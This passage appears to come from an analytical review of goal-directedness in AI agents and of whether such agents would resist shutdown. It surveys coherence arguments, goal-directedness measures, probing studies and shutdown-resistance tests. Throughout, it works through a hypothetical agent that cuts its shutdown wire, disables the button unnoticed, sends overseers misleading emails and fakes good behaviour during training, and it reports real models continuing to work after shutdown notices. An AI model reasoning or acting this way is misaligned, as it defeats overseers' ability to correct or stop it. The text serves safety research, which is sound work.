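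Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it would still be a great advance to prove that doctors should treat patients in an emergency as if they had health points. Ngo agreed that the numbers might help doctors set priorities, but not that they would help anyone understand a liver. The analogy seems apt. Expected utility is a good tool for working out what an agent with known preferences should do, which is its role in the resistance inequality. It is much less helpful for finding out whether a trained network has preferences, or what they are.

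Grace and Shah ended up largely agreeing. Grace distinguished weak goals, where an agent is drawn towards some outcomes at least sometimes, from strong goals, where it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that coherence arguments could explain how an agent with weak goals comes to have strong ones, though neither knew how large the effect would be. Coherence arguments can't show that an intelligent system has goals in the first place. In 2021 Shah thought it questionable at best whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

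Training could supply the missing premise. Suppose designers score the fact-discovering agent by how many facts are in its database in December, and adjust it to raise the score. A version that kept moving its equipment back and forth between the archive and the laboratory would find fewer facts, so training would tend to eliminate the habit. Some utility function over histories assigns high utility to moving the equipment back and forth, but the designers aren't scoring the agent by that function. Training by results should therefore produce agents that are good at bringing about results, and companies have strong reasons to train agents this way.

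This is a good argument, and probably the best reason to expect capable agents to care about outcomes. But it depends mainly on how people train AI systems, and very little on the theorem. How thoroughly training removes inconsistencies also depends on whether the agent meets other agents there, and machine-learning models have mostly trained alone. *Agency and Coherence* points out that other agents would seek out an incoherent agent's weaknesses and exploit them, whereas an incoherent agent surrounded by inanimate matter falls into traps only by chance.

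Training by results also doesn't show that an agent would care only about outcomes. An agent that counts only facts would do well in training, but an agent that also refused on principle to touch the wire would do well too, as long as touching the wire never produced more facts during training. Designers could also penalise an agent for touching the wire, but they would then be scoring its actions as well as its results.

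### What overseers could conclude

If the overseers of the fact-discovering agent learn that it maximises expected utility and that its utility function is over histories, they have learned nothing about whether it will cut the wire.

But an agent that gives a very low utility to every history in which it cuts the wire is perfectly coherent, and nobody could exploit it merely because it has this preference. So a designer can aim for an agent that never resists without making it irrational. The hard part, as before, is specifying that preference correctly and giving it to the agent.

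Now suppose the agent's utility depends only on the state of the world at the end of December. If only the number of facts matters, then with the earlier figures the agent expects 76 facts if it leaves the wire alone and 91 if it cuts the wire, so it cuts the wire. Its designers might try to prevent this by making an intact wire at the end of December worth 30 facts. Leaving the wire alone would then be worth 106, and cutting it would still be worth 91.

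But the agent could instead cut the wire in January and mend it just before the end of December. Suppose mending it takes time in which the agent could have found 2 facts, and that, as before, there is a 5% chance that its overseers shut it down anyway, in which case the wire stays cut. This plan has an expected utility of 0.95 × (100 + 30 − 2) + 0.05 × 20 − 5 = 117.6, so the agent spends nearly the whole year with its shutdown button disconnected. The designers would need a utility function over histories to penalise the cut itself even when the agent mends the wire afterwards.

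## Goal-directedness as a way of predicting behaviour

Overseers learn very little from knowing that an agent maximises some utility function, because they can always find a function that fits once they know what the agent does. A goal is more informative if it helps them predict what the agent will do next. Fernandez's test for the twitching robot relied on this idea, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

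### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

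The prediction can be useful without being exact. In chess, assuming that the opponent wants to win usually narrows many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen likely ones.

Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. This doesn't include everything, because fitting beliefs and desires to behaviour we already know is not predicting it. We could say that a lectern stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put and chose those beliefs and desires to fit. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot is also chosen to fit behaviour we already know.

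People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but Dennett argues that how well it works is a "perfectly objective" fact that doesn't depend on who is watching. Martians who could predict people particle by particle wouldn't need to think about human desires, but he says they would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different finger movements, all with the same effect on the market, and someone who tracked only particles wouldn't see what the movements had in common. Dennett does accept that two rival interpretations might work about equally well.

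Under this definition, a goal-directed agent may or may not resist its overseers. If the fact-discovering agent wants as many facts as possible, we would expect it to search good archives, and also to cut the wire when that would gain it 15 facts. If it searches well but leaves the wire alone, even though it knows about the 15 facts, then the goal "as many facts as possible without touching the wire" predicts its behaviour better. The two goals predict the same behaviour until the agent could gain facts by cutting the wire.

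### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice of stance into a calculation. It describes a system either as a device, with a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, or as an agent, with a goal that it pursues more or less well. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. Describing the network that picks AlphaGo's moves as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, but the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is short. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

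"Agents and Devices" starts with even odds between describing a system as a device and describing it as an agent, then updates them by how probable each description made the observed behaviour. In the paper's tests, a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. The device descriptions let the triangle react only to its last move and whatever is in front of it, while the agent descriptions have it heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 100 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to one. The odds still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach at all.

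### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead of a choice between two labels. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, entropy being a measure of randomness. It takes three steps:

1. Choose a candidate utility function, such as one that rewards a mouse for getting cheese.
2. For each level of expected utility that the system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. This is the behaviour to expect from something that pursues the goal with that much success, if one assumes nothing else about it.
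3. Find which of these policies best predicts what the system actually does, and measure how much better it predicts than pure chance.

For a single decision, the score is the average value of

ln p − ln(1/n),

where p is the probability that the best of these policies gave to the action the system took, and n is the number of actions available. With several decisions, one adds up the scores.

In the paper's main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, so its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Other policies have the same expected utility. For example, a mouse could go to the cheese every time it is on the left but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. The most random policy with this expected utility goes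 to the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on.

That policy's average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a coin toss, it is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its average log probability is 0 and its score is 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

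A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for a system that does worse than chance. Overseers would want this change, because without it an agent that always protected its shutdown button would get the same score as one that always broke it.

If the goal is unknown, one can choose some features of the world, score every utility function over them, and take the highest score. The features have to exclude the agent's own actions, because otherwise every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score under Shah's construction.

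MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. As they widened the goal from one square to four, an optimal agent's score for that goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies do well when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. But the highest score over all the utility functions they tried stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares and its behaviour looked as if only those squares were its goal.

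### Whether behaviour would change if its effects did

Leaving out actions doesn't fully deal with the twitching robot. Suppose the robot could either twitch on the spot or walk away. Since it always twitches, it gets the highest possible score for the goal of staying where it is, although it may have no such goal.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise a similar objection to Orseau and colleagues' method, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They define an agent as something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, and the robot would presumably keep twitching even if twitching carried it across the room.

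In the paper's example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right, but has a 25% chance of slipping to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, that probability falls to 0.3. A mouse that wants cheese, and has had time to learn about the change, will choose left.

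Overseers could use this idea to study an agent's emails. Suppose the fact-discovering agent often emails reassuring reports to the person who decides whether to press the button. If it stops when it learns that this person no longer makes the decision, it was probably sending them to influence the decision.

Most policies trained by reinforcement learning fail this test on their own, because they no longer adapt once training ends. Kenton and colleagues therefore count such a policy as an agent only together with the process that created it. They say the same of a thermostat, which won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. But a policy that learned to cut wires in training could still cut them afterwards, so overseers shouldn't be reassured if it fails to count as an agent.

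MacDermott and colleagues criticise this approach because it gives only a yes-or-no answer and depends on how the modeller labels the variables. But they concede that studying how a system responds to changes might help separate its true goals from goals that merely happen to fit its behaviour.

### No cheese, black holes and two mice

The philosophers Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections are variations on the mouse example.

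MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's score is zero whenever it can't affect the utility function. Rajcic and Søgaard nevertheless conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. If there is no cheese, for example, every way of moving is equally good at getting it, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge in a footnote that the score is zero, but reply that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but it isn't a problem for the definition, because a score of zero means only that the behaviour is no evidence of the goal.

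They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the answer here may depend on how one models the situation, since the mouse's choice leads to different states. But the proof relies only on every policy having the same expected utility. The most random policy is then pure chance, so the score is again zero.

A related worry is that a system may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it. Rajcic and Søgaard point to a possible solution in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, where Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) measure how far a model uses the abilities it has. Most of the leading models they tested didn't fully use their abilities. This measure works only if testers know what a model can do. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness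 in Language Model Agents* that a system with the wrong goals might fail a safety test because failing served those goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not want cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. The score can separate two such goals only if they predict different behaviour in the situations observed. Dennett gives some reason to think the problem shrinks for more capable systems. A simple thermostat would work just as well attached to a water tank, so its behaviour hardly shows that its goal is about heat. A system that could also see people shivering, buy fuel and check the weather stripping would leave far fewer interpretations open. Still, the goals "discover facts" and "discover facts while the overseers allow it" predict the same behaviour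 until the overseers stop allowing it.

In their last example, two mice decide simultaneously, and each can see what the other decides. Each decision then depends on the other, and the causal model that the score relies on doesn't allow such circles. Game theory offers ways around this, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Part of the difficulty comes from the example's setup, because two mice that move at the same instant can't each see the other's move first. If each sees only the other's previous move, the circle disappears.

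One could also treat the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings, but the resulting score would hold only while the second mouse kept behaving the same way. This limits how useful the score would be to overseers, who are in the second mouse's position. They would respond to a worrying score, and an agent that knew this would have a reason to behave differently while they were measuring it.

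Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. Dennett could largely agree, since how well a model fits is an objective fact. Once the goal and situations are specified, the score is no more subjective than the distance from a particular town. Reporting the score without them would be a mistake.

### What overseers can learn from a score

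Overseers may not think of the right goal to test. Arghal and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through small mazes. When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key every time. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Someone who tested only for the goal of reaching the exit would have missed this tendency.

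The situations matter even more. Suppose the overseers lock the fact-discovering agent's button in a room it can't reach and cut off its email. Nothing it does then affects whether anyone presses the button, so its score towards keeping the button unpressed is zero. The score would be zero whether the agent would cut the wire at the first opportunity or never. A more capable agent can affect more things, and we can't predict how it will use a new ability from a score measured before it had that ability.

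An agent that can affect its button may have reasons to leave it alone for now. For example, the weak agent only discovered useful facts until it could disable the button unnoticed. Before then, the goal of discovering useful facts would have predicted its choices perfectly.

Even knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that maximises a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where people have watched it. One example is a medical AI that has learned how two treatments work and then meets patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models the AI might have, which agree on everything observed so far but favour different treatments for these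 patients.

An agent's past behaviour sometimes rules out certain choices, and watching the agent in several environments can rule out more. But if the agent learns only that some part of its world has changed, and not how, its past behaviour provably rules out nothing. A vague notice that the shutdown procedure had changed might have this effect. The proof allows for every model of the world that fits the observations, however strange, so a real agent may well be more predictable.

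A high score for goal-directedness towards avoiding shutdown would therefore be a serious warning if the agent also does better than chance at avoiding it. A low score is only weak evidence that the agent won't resist later. To get stronger evidence, overseers would have to watch the agent when it could affect its shutdown button, or believed it could. A decoy button would be safer than a real one, but the result would mean little if the agent recognised the decoy, and a superintelligence would be more likely to recognise it than a less capable agent.

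## Goal-directedness as planning inside the system

An agent that behaves well only when people are watching might still be caught if they could see how it makes its choices. This is one reason to define goal-directedness by what happens inside a system rather than by what the system does. Suppose two fact-discovering agents have left the wire alone all year. One has compared cutting it with leaving it and is waiting for a better moment, while the other has never considered cutting it. Only the first is planning to resist, although the two have behaved the same way.

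### Searching for what scores well

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known definition of this kind. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Most networks that classify images aren't optimisers either, because the search for a network that makes few errors happened during training, and the resulting network does no search of its own.

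Training can also produce a network that does search, and Hubinger and colleagues expect this mainly when a task varies a lot. They illustrate the idea with a small model that measures the work of finding a good policy in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning habits, which it must spread over N different situations, or it can spend f(x) bits on building a system that does x bits of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then gets

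(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of searching ability takes 10 bits of training to build. With 5 situations, habits alone give each one 200 bits. Adding a bit of searching ability would take 2 bits of tuning away from each situation, so training does better to stick with habits. With 100 situations, habits give each one only 10 bits, while a system that does all its own searching gets 100.

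Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model's assumptions are questionable, but its basic idea is plausible. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, whereas the best chess programs they knew of searched through possible moves. A superintelligence would face an enormous variety of situations, so it would probably do some searching too.

Internal planning alone wouldn't be enough to make a system resist its overseers. Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that fakes good behaviour during training so that training won't change its objective. They think this requires an objective that extends past the next change, some knowledge of what training is selecting for, and an expectation that the threat of change will eventually end. In their example, a robot's objective is to reach corner B of a grid, but its trainers want it to go to corner A. It will make five runs, and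 the trainers can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, it gets there once before they change it. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the remaining three.

### Six traits and what resistance needs

Richard Ngo, who compared utility to a video game character's health points, sees two problems with this definition. It is unclear what it would mean for even a human brain to represent something explicitly. The definition also puts people who make plans in the same category as gradient descent, the standard method of training a network through many small adjustments. In 2020 Ngo proposed six traits instead, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

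1. Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
2. Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
3. Consequentialism: it judges plans by the value of their outcomes.
4. Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects over large distances and long periods.
5. Coherence: it is internally unified behind the plan it judges best.
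6. Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

Resistance needs only part of the first trait. If the fact-discovering agent didn't know that its behaviour affected anything, it would have no reason to cut a wire. But it needn't know that it runs on the machine it is protecting. It could protect the machine in room 3 simply because it predicts that switching that machine off would mean fewer facts are discovered.

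Cutting a wire takes one step, so the agent doesn't need long plans, but it does need to consider that step. An agent that thought only about which archive to search next would never consider cutting the wire. If the button were behind a locked door, the agent would need a longer plan.

Consequentialism is central to the five-premise argument, in which the agent resists because of the consequences it expects. An agent could also resist without reasoning about consequences, perhaps by following a rule against letting anyone touch its equipment, or out of a habit that training happened to reward. Such resistance would probably be narrower, since an agent that guarded its equipment by rule would have no reason to send its overseers a misleading email.

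The agent has to care about what happens after the interference, but if somebody is already reaching for the shutdown button, caring about the next few minutes may be enough.

Coherence matters far more for sustaining a long deception than for cutting a wire. If an agent has a 99% chance of sticking to its plan at each step, it will complete a one-step plan 99% of the time and a 500-step plan less than 1% of the time. Flexibility matters when the overseers respond, for example by reconnecting the wire.

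So the traits an agent needs to get past its overseers depend heavily on the overseers' precautions, and modest amounts could be enough if those overseers are careless. An agent with all six traits might never resist, because, as Ngo points out, its goal might be to remain subordinate to people.

### A planner that pursues nothing

A route planner is a hard case for these definitions. When a driver asks for a route from Leeds to Bristol, the planner searches through possible routes, estimates how long each would take and returns the fastest. Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms as optimisers, so the planner meets their definition. Ngo would call it consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around congestion. But it isn't trying to get anyone to Bristol. If the driver ignores the route or turns the device off halfway, the planner does nothing to prevent it.

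This is partly because the planner considers only routes, and none of them involves its off switch. It is also because the planner scores routes on a map. Its search ends when it finds the fastest one, and that route's score stays the same whether or not the car ever arrives.

A more general planner might plan much more than routes. Suppose its map covers the whole laboratory, including the wire, and people ask it which actions by the fact-discovering agent would yield the most facts by the end of December. With the earlier figures, cutting the wire is worth 91 facts and leaving it alone is worth 76, so the planner prints a plan that begins with cutting the wire. It still has no preference about whether anyone follows the plan. The overseers can read it, object to the first step and ask for another plan.

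If the planner is connected to equipment that carries out each plan and then requests the next one, the combined system will cut the wire, even though the planner itself hasn't changed. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether the whole system is goal-directed than whether the planner is.

People disagree about whether highly capable planners would stay like the route planner. Ngo argues that agency is a set of abilities that training has to select for, not something that simply emerges from intelligence. A language model could become good enough to answer questions no person can, without acquiring any of the six traits. But Ngo also gives reasons to expect that highly capable systems will acquire them. Systems trained in open-ended environments will generally do better if they think about the long-term effects of their actions, and a system that works out for itself how to help its users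 may be more valuable than one that only answers questions.

A commenter on the post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* makes a stronger argument against the idea that planners will remain indifferent. A system that couldn't stay coherent over long chains of reasoning might outdo most people at most tasks, but it couldn't solve new problems by breaking them down into ones it had already solved. AI companies want systems that can do this, so they are deliberately training for coherence.

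This is a good reason to expect general planners to be coherent, but a system can produce a coherent plan without having the goal of getting it carried out. For example, a program can find a route from Lisbon to Vladivostok that works over thousands of miles without aiming to get anyone to drive it. A planner could probably become very capable and still lack such a goal. The main pressure against keeping planners this way comes from customers, who would usually rather have a job done than read a plan for doing it. Even if people did read the plans, they might miss one harmful step among ten thousand.

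### Looking for plans in a network

Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out whether it is planning, and Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can find goals there. Two systems might pursue the same goal by completely different internal means. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system, as with a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow.

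They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to identify each network's task from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The program did no better than chance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the networks only sorted data points into groups and so, like the bottle cap, had no goals by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

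Arghal and colleagues studied a network's internal activity instead of its weights. The network was GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that kept pursuing useless keys, and they examined it as it found its way through mazes. Their main tool was the probe, a small program trained to read information from a network's activity. One probe reconstructed the maze square by square and got about 70% of the squares right. It was poor at identifying walls, but its best guesses about the positions of the model and the exit were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes.

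Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's moves made sense on the reconstructed map. On average, 82.5% of them were the best available moves on that map. About 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct on the map, so the model may often have been heading for the exit using an inaccurate internal map. However, slightly more of its moves, about 87%, were the best available in the real maze, so the probe evidently missed some of the model's information about the maze. They suggest that this is because they reduced the model's imprecise representation of each position to a single square.

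Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about the maze and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for a random guess. For the first five moves together, the best result was 7.3%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Guessing is a weak baseline, because a probe could beat it partly by learning which paths are common. Still, the results suggest that the model had something like a plan, though not a detailed one.

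A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity. Changing a single layer didn't affect its choices; they had to change every layer at once. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store goals and keep them stable. The maze results suggest this will be difficult even for a small model with a simple task.

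Overseers might not need to find an agent's goal, though. Knowing whether the fact-discovering agent was thinking about its wire would help a great deal. Other agents might represent the wire differently, but that would matter less because the overseers would need to read only one agent. They might have to retrain the probe whenever that agent changed.

### How hard models try

A system can also plan without putting much effort into its goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues score a model by

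(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different readings each time. The researchers estimated what a model could do by testing it separately on each part of the task, such as measuring a block. Suppose that picking blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm, that the model measures well enough to build one of 17 cm, and that it actually builds one of 16 cm. Its score is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

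The tests covered eight models from early 2025 or before, with 30 runs of each task at each number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once and moved on. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but they were still well short of what its abilities allowed.

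Those models are now old, and newer ones work through far longer tasks. Such a test is also limited for any model, because it covers only the goal in the instructions. A model might take too few measurements because its training also favoured short answers. A low score would then mean that it was balancing two goals, and it might pursue some other goal with much more effort.

### Whether mistakes follow a goal

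If a system were pursuing a goal other than the one people gave it, its mistakes should tend to point the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this by giving models the same tasks at least 30 times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

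For example, suppose a model repeatedly tries to write a program that passes a certain test, and succeeds in 60% of its attempts. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average squared error is 0.4. The average score of 0.6 is 0.4 below the target, so bias² is 0.16. Variance is the remaining 0.24, which is 60% of the error. On pass-or-fail tests like this one, variance's share of the error equals the pass rate, which is the chance that a failed attempt would have succeeded if the model had tried again. A high share can therefore mean that the model usually succeeds.

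Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The more the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance, even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the second trend was noisy. Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every attempt at one question about being disconnected.

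Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The pattern might depend more on the questions than on the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of a question's possible answers than a short chain can. If so, longer attempts would vary more, whichever model was answering.

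*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* objects to the measure itself, because a model that almost never made mistakes could still count as highly incoherent. In the discussion of that post, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing name for the consistency of errors across attempts, and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. Another reply defended extending the results to superintelligence by arguing that trends in small AI systems have often continued in much larger ones. That is fair in general, but the trend with model size was mixed in these experiments.

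Inconsistency is also less reassuring when one mistake is enough to disable oversight. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance each day of cutting its wire for no particular reason. It isn't pursuing anything, but the wire has only about a 4% chance of lasting 30 days.

Hägele and colleagues also make an exception for goals that people train into a system by mistake. They worry that these errors would come to dominate as models became more capable and their other errors shrank. The agent whose makers left out the word "useful" is an example, because getting better at its task would also make it better at discovering useless facts.

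### What shutdown tests support

In some tests, AI models have continued working despite a notice that they would be shut down. Thorstad considers how people might argue from this to existential risk. They might reason that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, so without substantial intervention some future systems probably will too. They might then conclude that some of those future systems will probably resist even when continuing to run would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

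Thorstad doesn't contest the first two steps but thinks the evidence gives little support to the last. The leading study, which used maths problems, covered a single task in which the models would cause no significant harm. Most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and Thorstad thinks most of the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The three leading models that stopped resisting when told how to comply also stopped when told they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

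These are good reasons not to infer much about a superintelligence from the tests. But the task involved no serious harm, which limits what either side can conclude. It doesn't show that the models would stop if carrying on would be disastrous. The behavior of the other twelve models also gives little reassurance to whoever oversees the thirteenth.

It is fair to infer from these results that a system may resist shutdown even though nobody set out to give it a wish to survive, and that telling it to allow shutdown doesn't always work. But the results varied too much with the model and the wording to predict how common this will be in later systems.

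It is also unclear why the models stopped resisting when they heard about their replacement. They may have understood what people wanted and complied, or they may have cared only about the task and expected the better system to finish it.

Continuing to work also doesn't show that a model had planned to avoid being shut down, because it might just have carried on with what it was doing. The difference matters for superintelligence because greater ability would make a plan to avoid shutdown more likely to succeed, but wouldn't obviously strengthen a habit of carrying on.

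## Goals with a limit on how much is wanted

An agent has no reason to plan against shutdown if it would gain nothing by staying on. Designers might therefore give it a goal it can finish, such as finding 20 facts instead of as many as possible. They could also limit what the goal covers, how much effort the agent puts into it, or how much else the agent changes along the way. These limits affect different parts of the resistance inequality, (g − f)(U − P) > c.

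A limit on amount shrinks U − P, because facts beyond the twentieth are worth nothing to the agent. A limit on scope does too. Suppose the agent counts only the facts in one archive, and expects to find 30 of them if it keeps running and 20 if someone shuts it down. With the earlier figures, cutting the wire changes the expected total by 0.25 × 10 − 5 = −2.5 facts, so the agent doesn't cut it. U is still larger than P, though, so resisting could be worthwhile if it sacrificed fewer facts. The limit also applies only to what the agent counts, not to what it does, so the agent could still cut a wire outside the archive if that helped it finish the last shelf.

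A limit on effort mostly affects f and c. An agent that thinks only briefly may never find a way to stop the button press, in which case f stays at 0.3. An agent that dislikes effort has a higher c, although cutting a wire may take much less effort than searching an archive. A penalty for side effects also raises c, as long as disabling the button counts as a side effect.

### Finding at least 20 facts

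Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if its database holds at least 20 genuine facts at the end of December and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then its probability of success. If it is certain that it already has 20 facts and that they will stay in the database, U and P are both 1, and it wouldn't resist shutdown even if resisting had no downside.

Until the agent has found 20 facts, the limit does much less to keep it from cutting the wire. If it has found 12, and has a 90% chance of reaching 20 if it stays on and no chance otherwise, cutting the wire raises its probability of success by 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. It will cut the wire unless doing so has a drawback that outweighs this gain.

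Bostrom replies that the agent can never be completely certain it has finished. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book, gives the example of an agent that wants only ten paperclips. Even after it seems to have made them, making more certain that there are ten always serves its goal better than stopping. It might turn most of the world's resources into equipment for checking.

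The fact-discovering agent could be unsure whether all 20 of its entries are true. Suppose it is 99% sure that they are, and rechecking them and replacing any false ones would make it 99.9% sure. Then U is 0.999 and P is 0.99, so cutting the wire gains 0.25 × 0.009 = 0.00225. That gain is tiny, but the agent cares about nothing else, so it resists whenever the downside of resisting is smaller than the gain, including when there is no downside.

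This is a good objection, but such a small gain is easy to outweigh. If there were even a 1% chance that cutting the wire would lead an angry overseer to wipe the database, the agent would leave the wire alone. The overseers could also promise to recheck the entries themselves after a shutdown, which would raise P. Or the designers could penalize effort slightly. With a penalty of 0.01 for rechecking, the agent wouldn't recheck even if it stayed on, and U would equal P. A superintelligence is the hard case, because it might be able to resist and recheck with almost no effort.

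A gradual limit can have a similar effect. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before, with a ceiling on the total value. In their main example, the utility of having w dollars is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning the AI a vast fortune and otherwise leaves it with nothing. The rebellion's expected utility is about 0.5, however vast the fortune. If people instead offer $394 for cooperating, and the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay, the offer's expected utility is 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), which is just over 0.5, so the AI cooperates. An AI that cared only about expected dollars would cooperate only if offered more than 98% of the fortune.

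Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that this wouldn't restrain an AI that was almost certain its rebellion would succeed. They hope to make deals with less powerful systems first and have those systems help with safety research.

### Stopping when a result is good enough

Bostrom's agent keeps checking because it maximises its probability of success. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. If the fact-discovering agent needs only a 95% chance of success and already has 99%, it can stop, and it has no reason to recheck its entries or protect its power supply. So two agents with the same bounded utility function can treat the button differently.

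*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) illustrates this distinction with paperclips. A satisficer that wants an expected nine paperclips is content once it is 90% sure it has made ten, whereas an agent that maximised a bounded utility function might count them over and over. But a commenter pointed out that the satisficer would also accept a minuscule chance of an astronomical number of paperclips, if the average came to nine or more. An agent that wanted an expected 20 facts could likewise settle for a one-in-a-million chance of 20 million, though one that maximised its chance of having at least 20 would reject that gamble.

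A satisficer with no reason to resist may also have no reason not to. Cutting the wire and rechecking every entry is good enough too, so it might do that. Another commenter noted that satisficing isn't well defined until someone specifies how the agent chooses between acceptable options.

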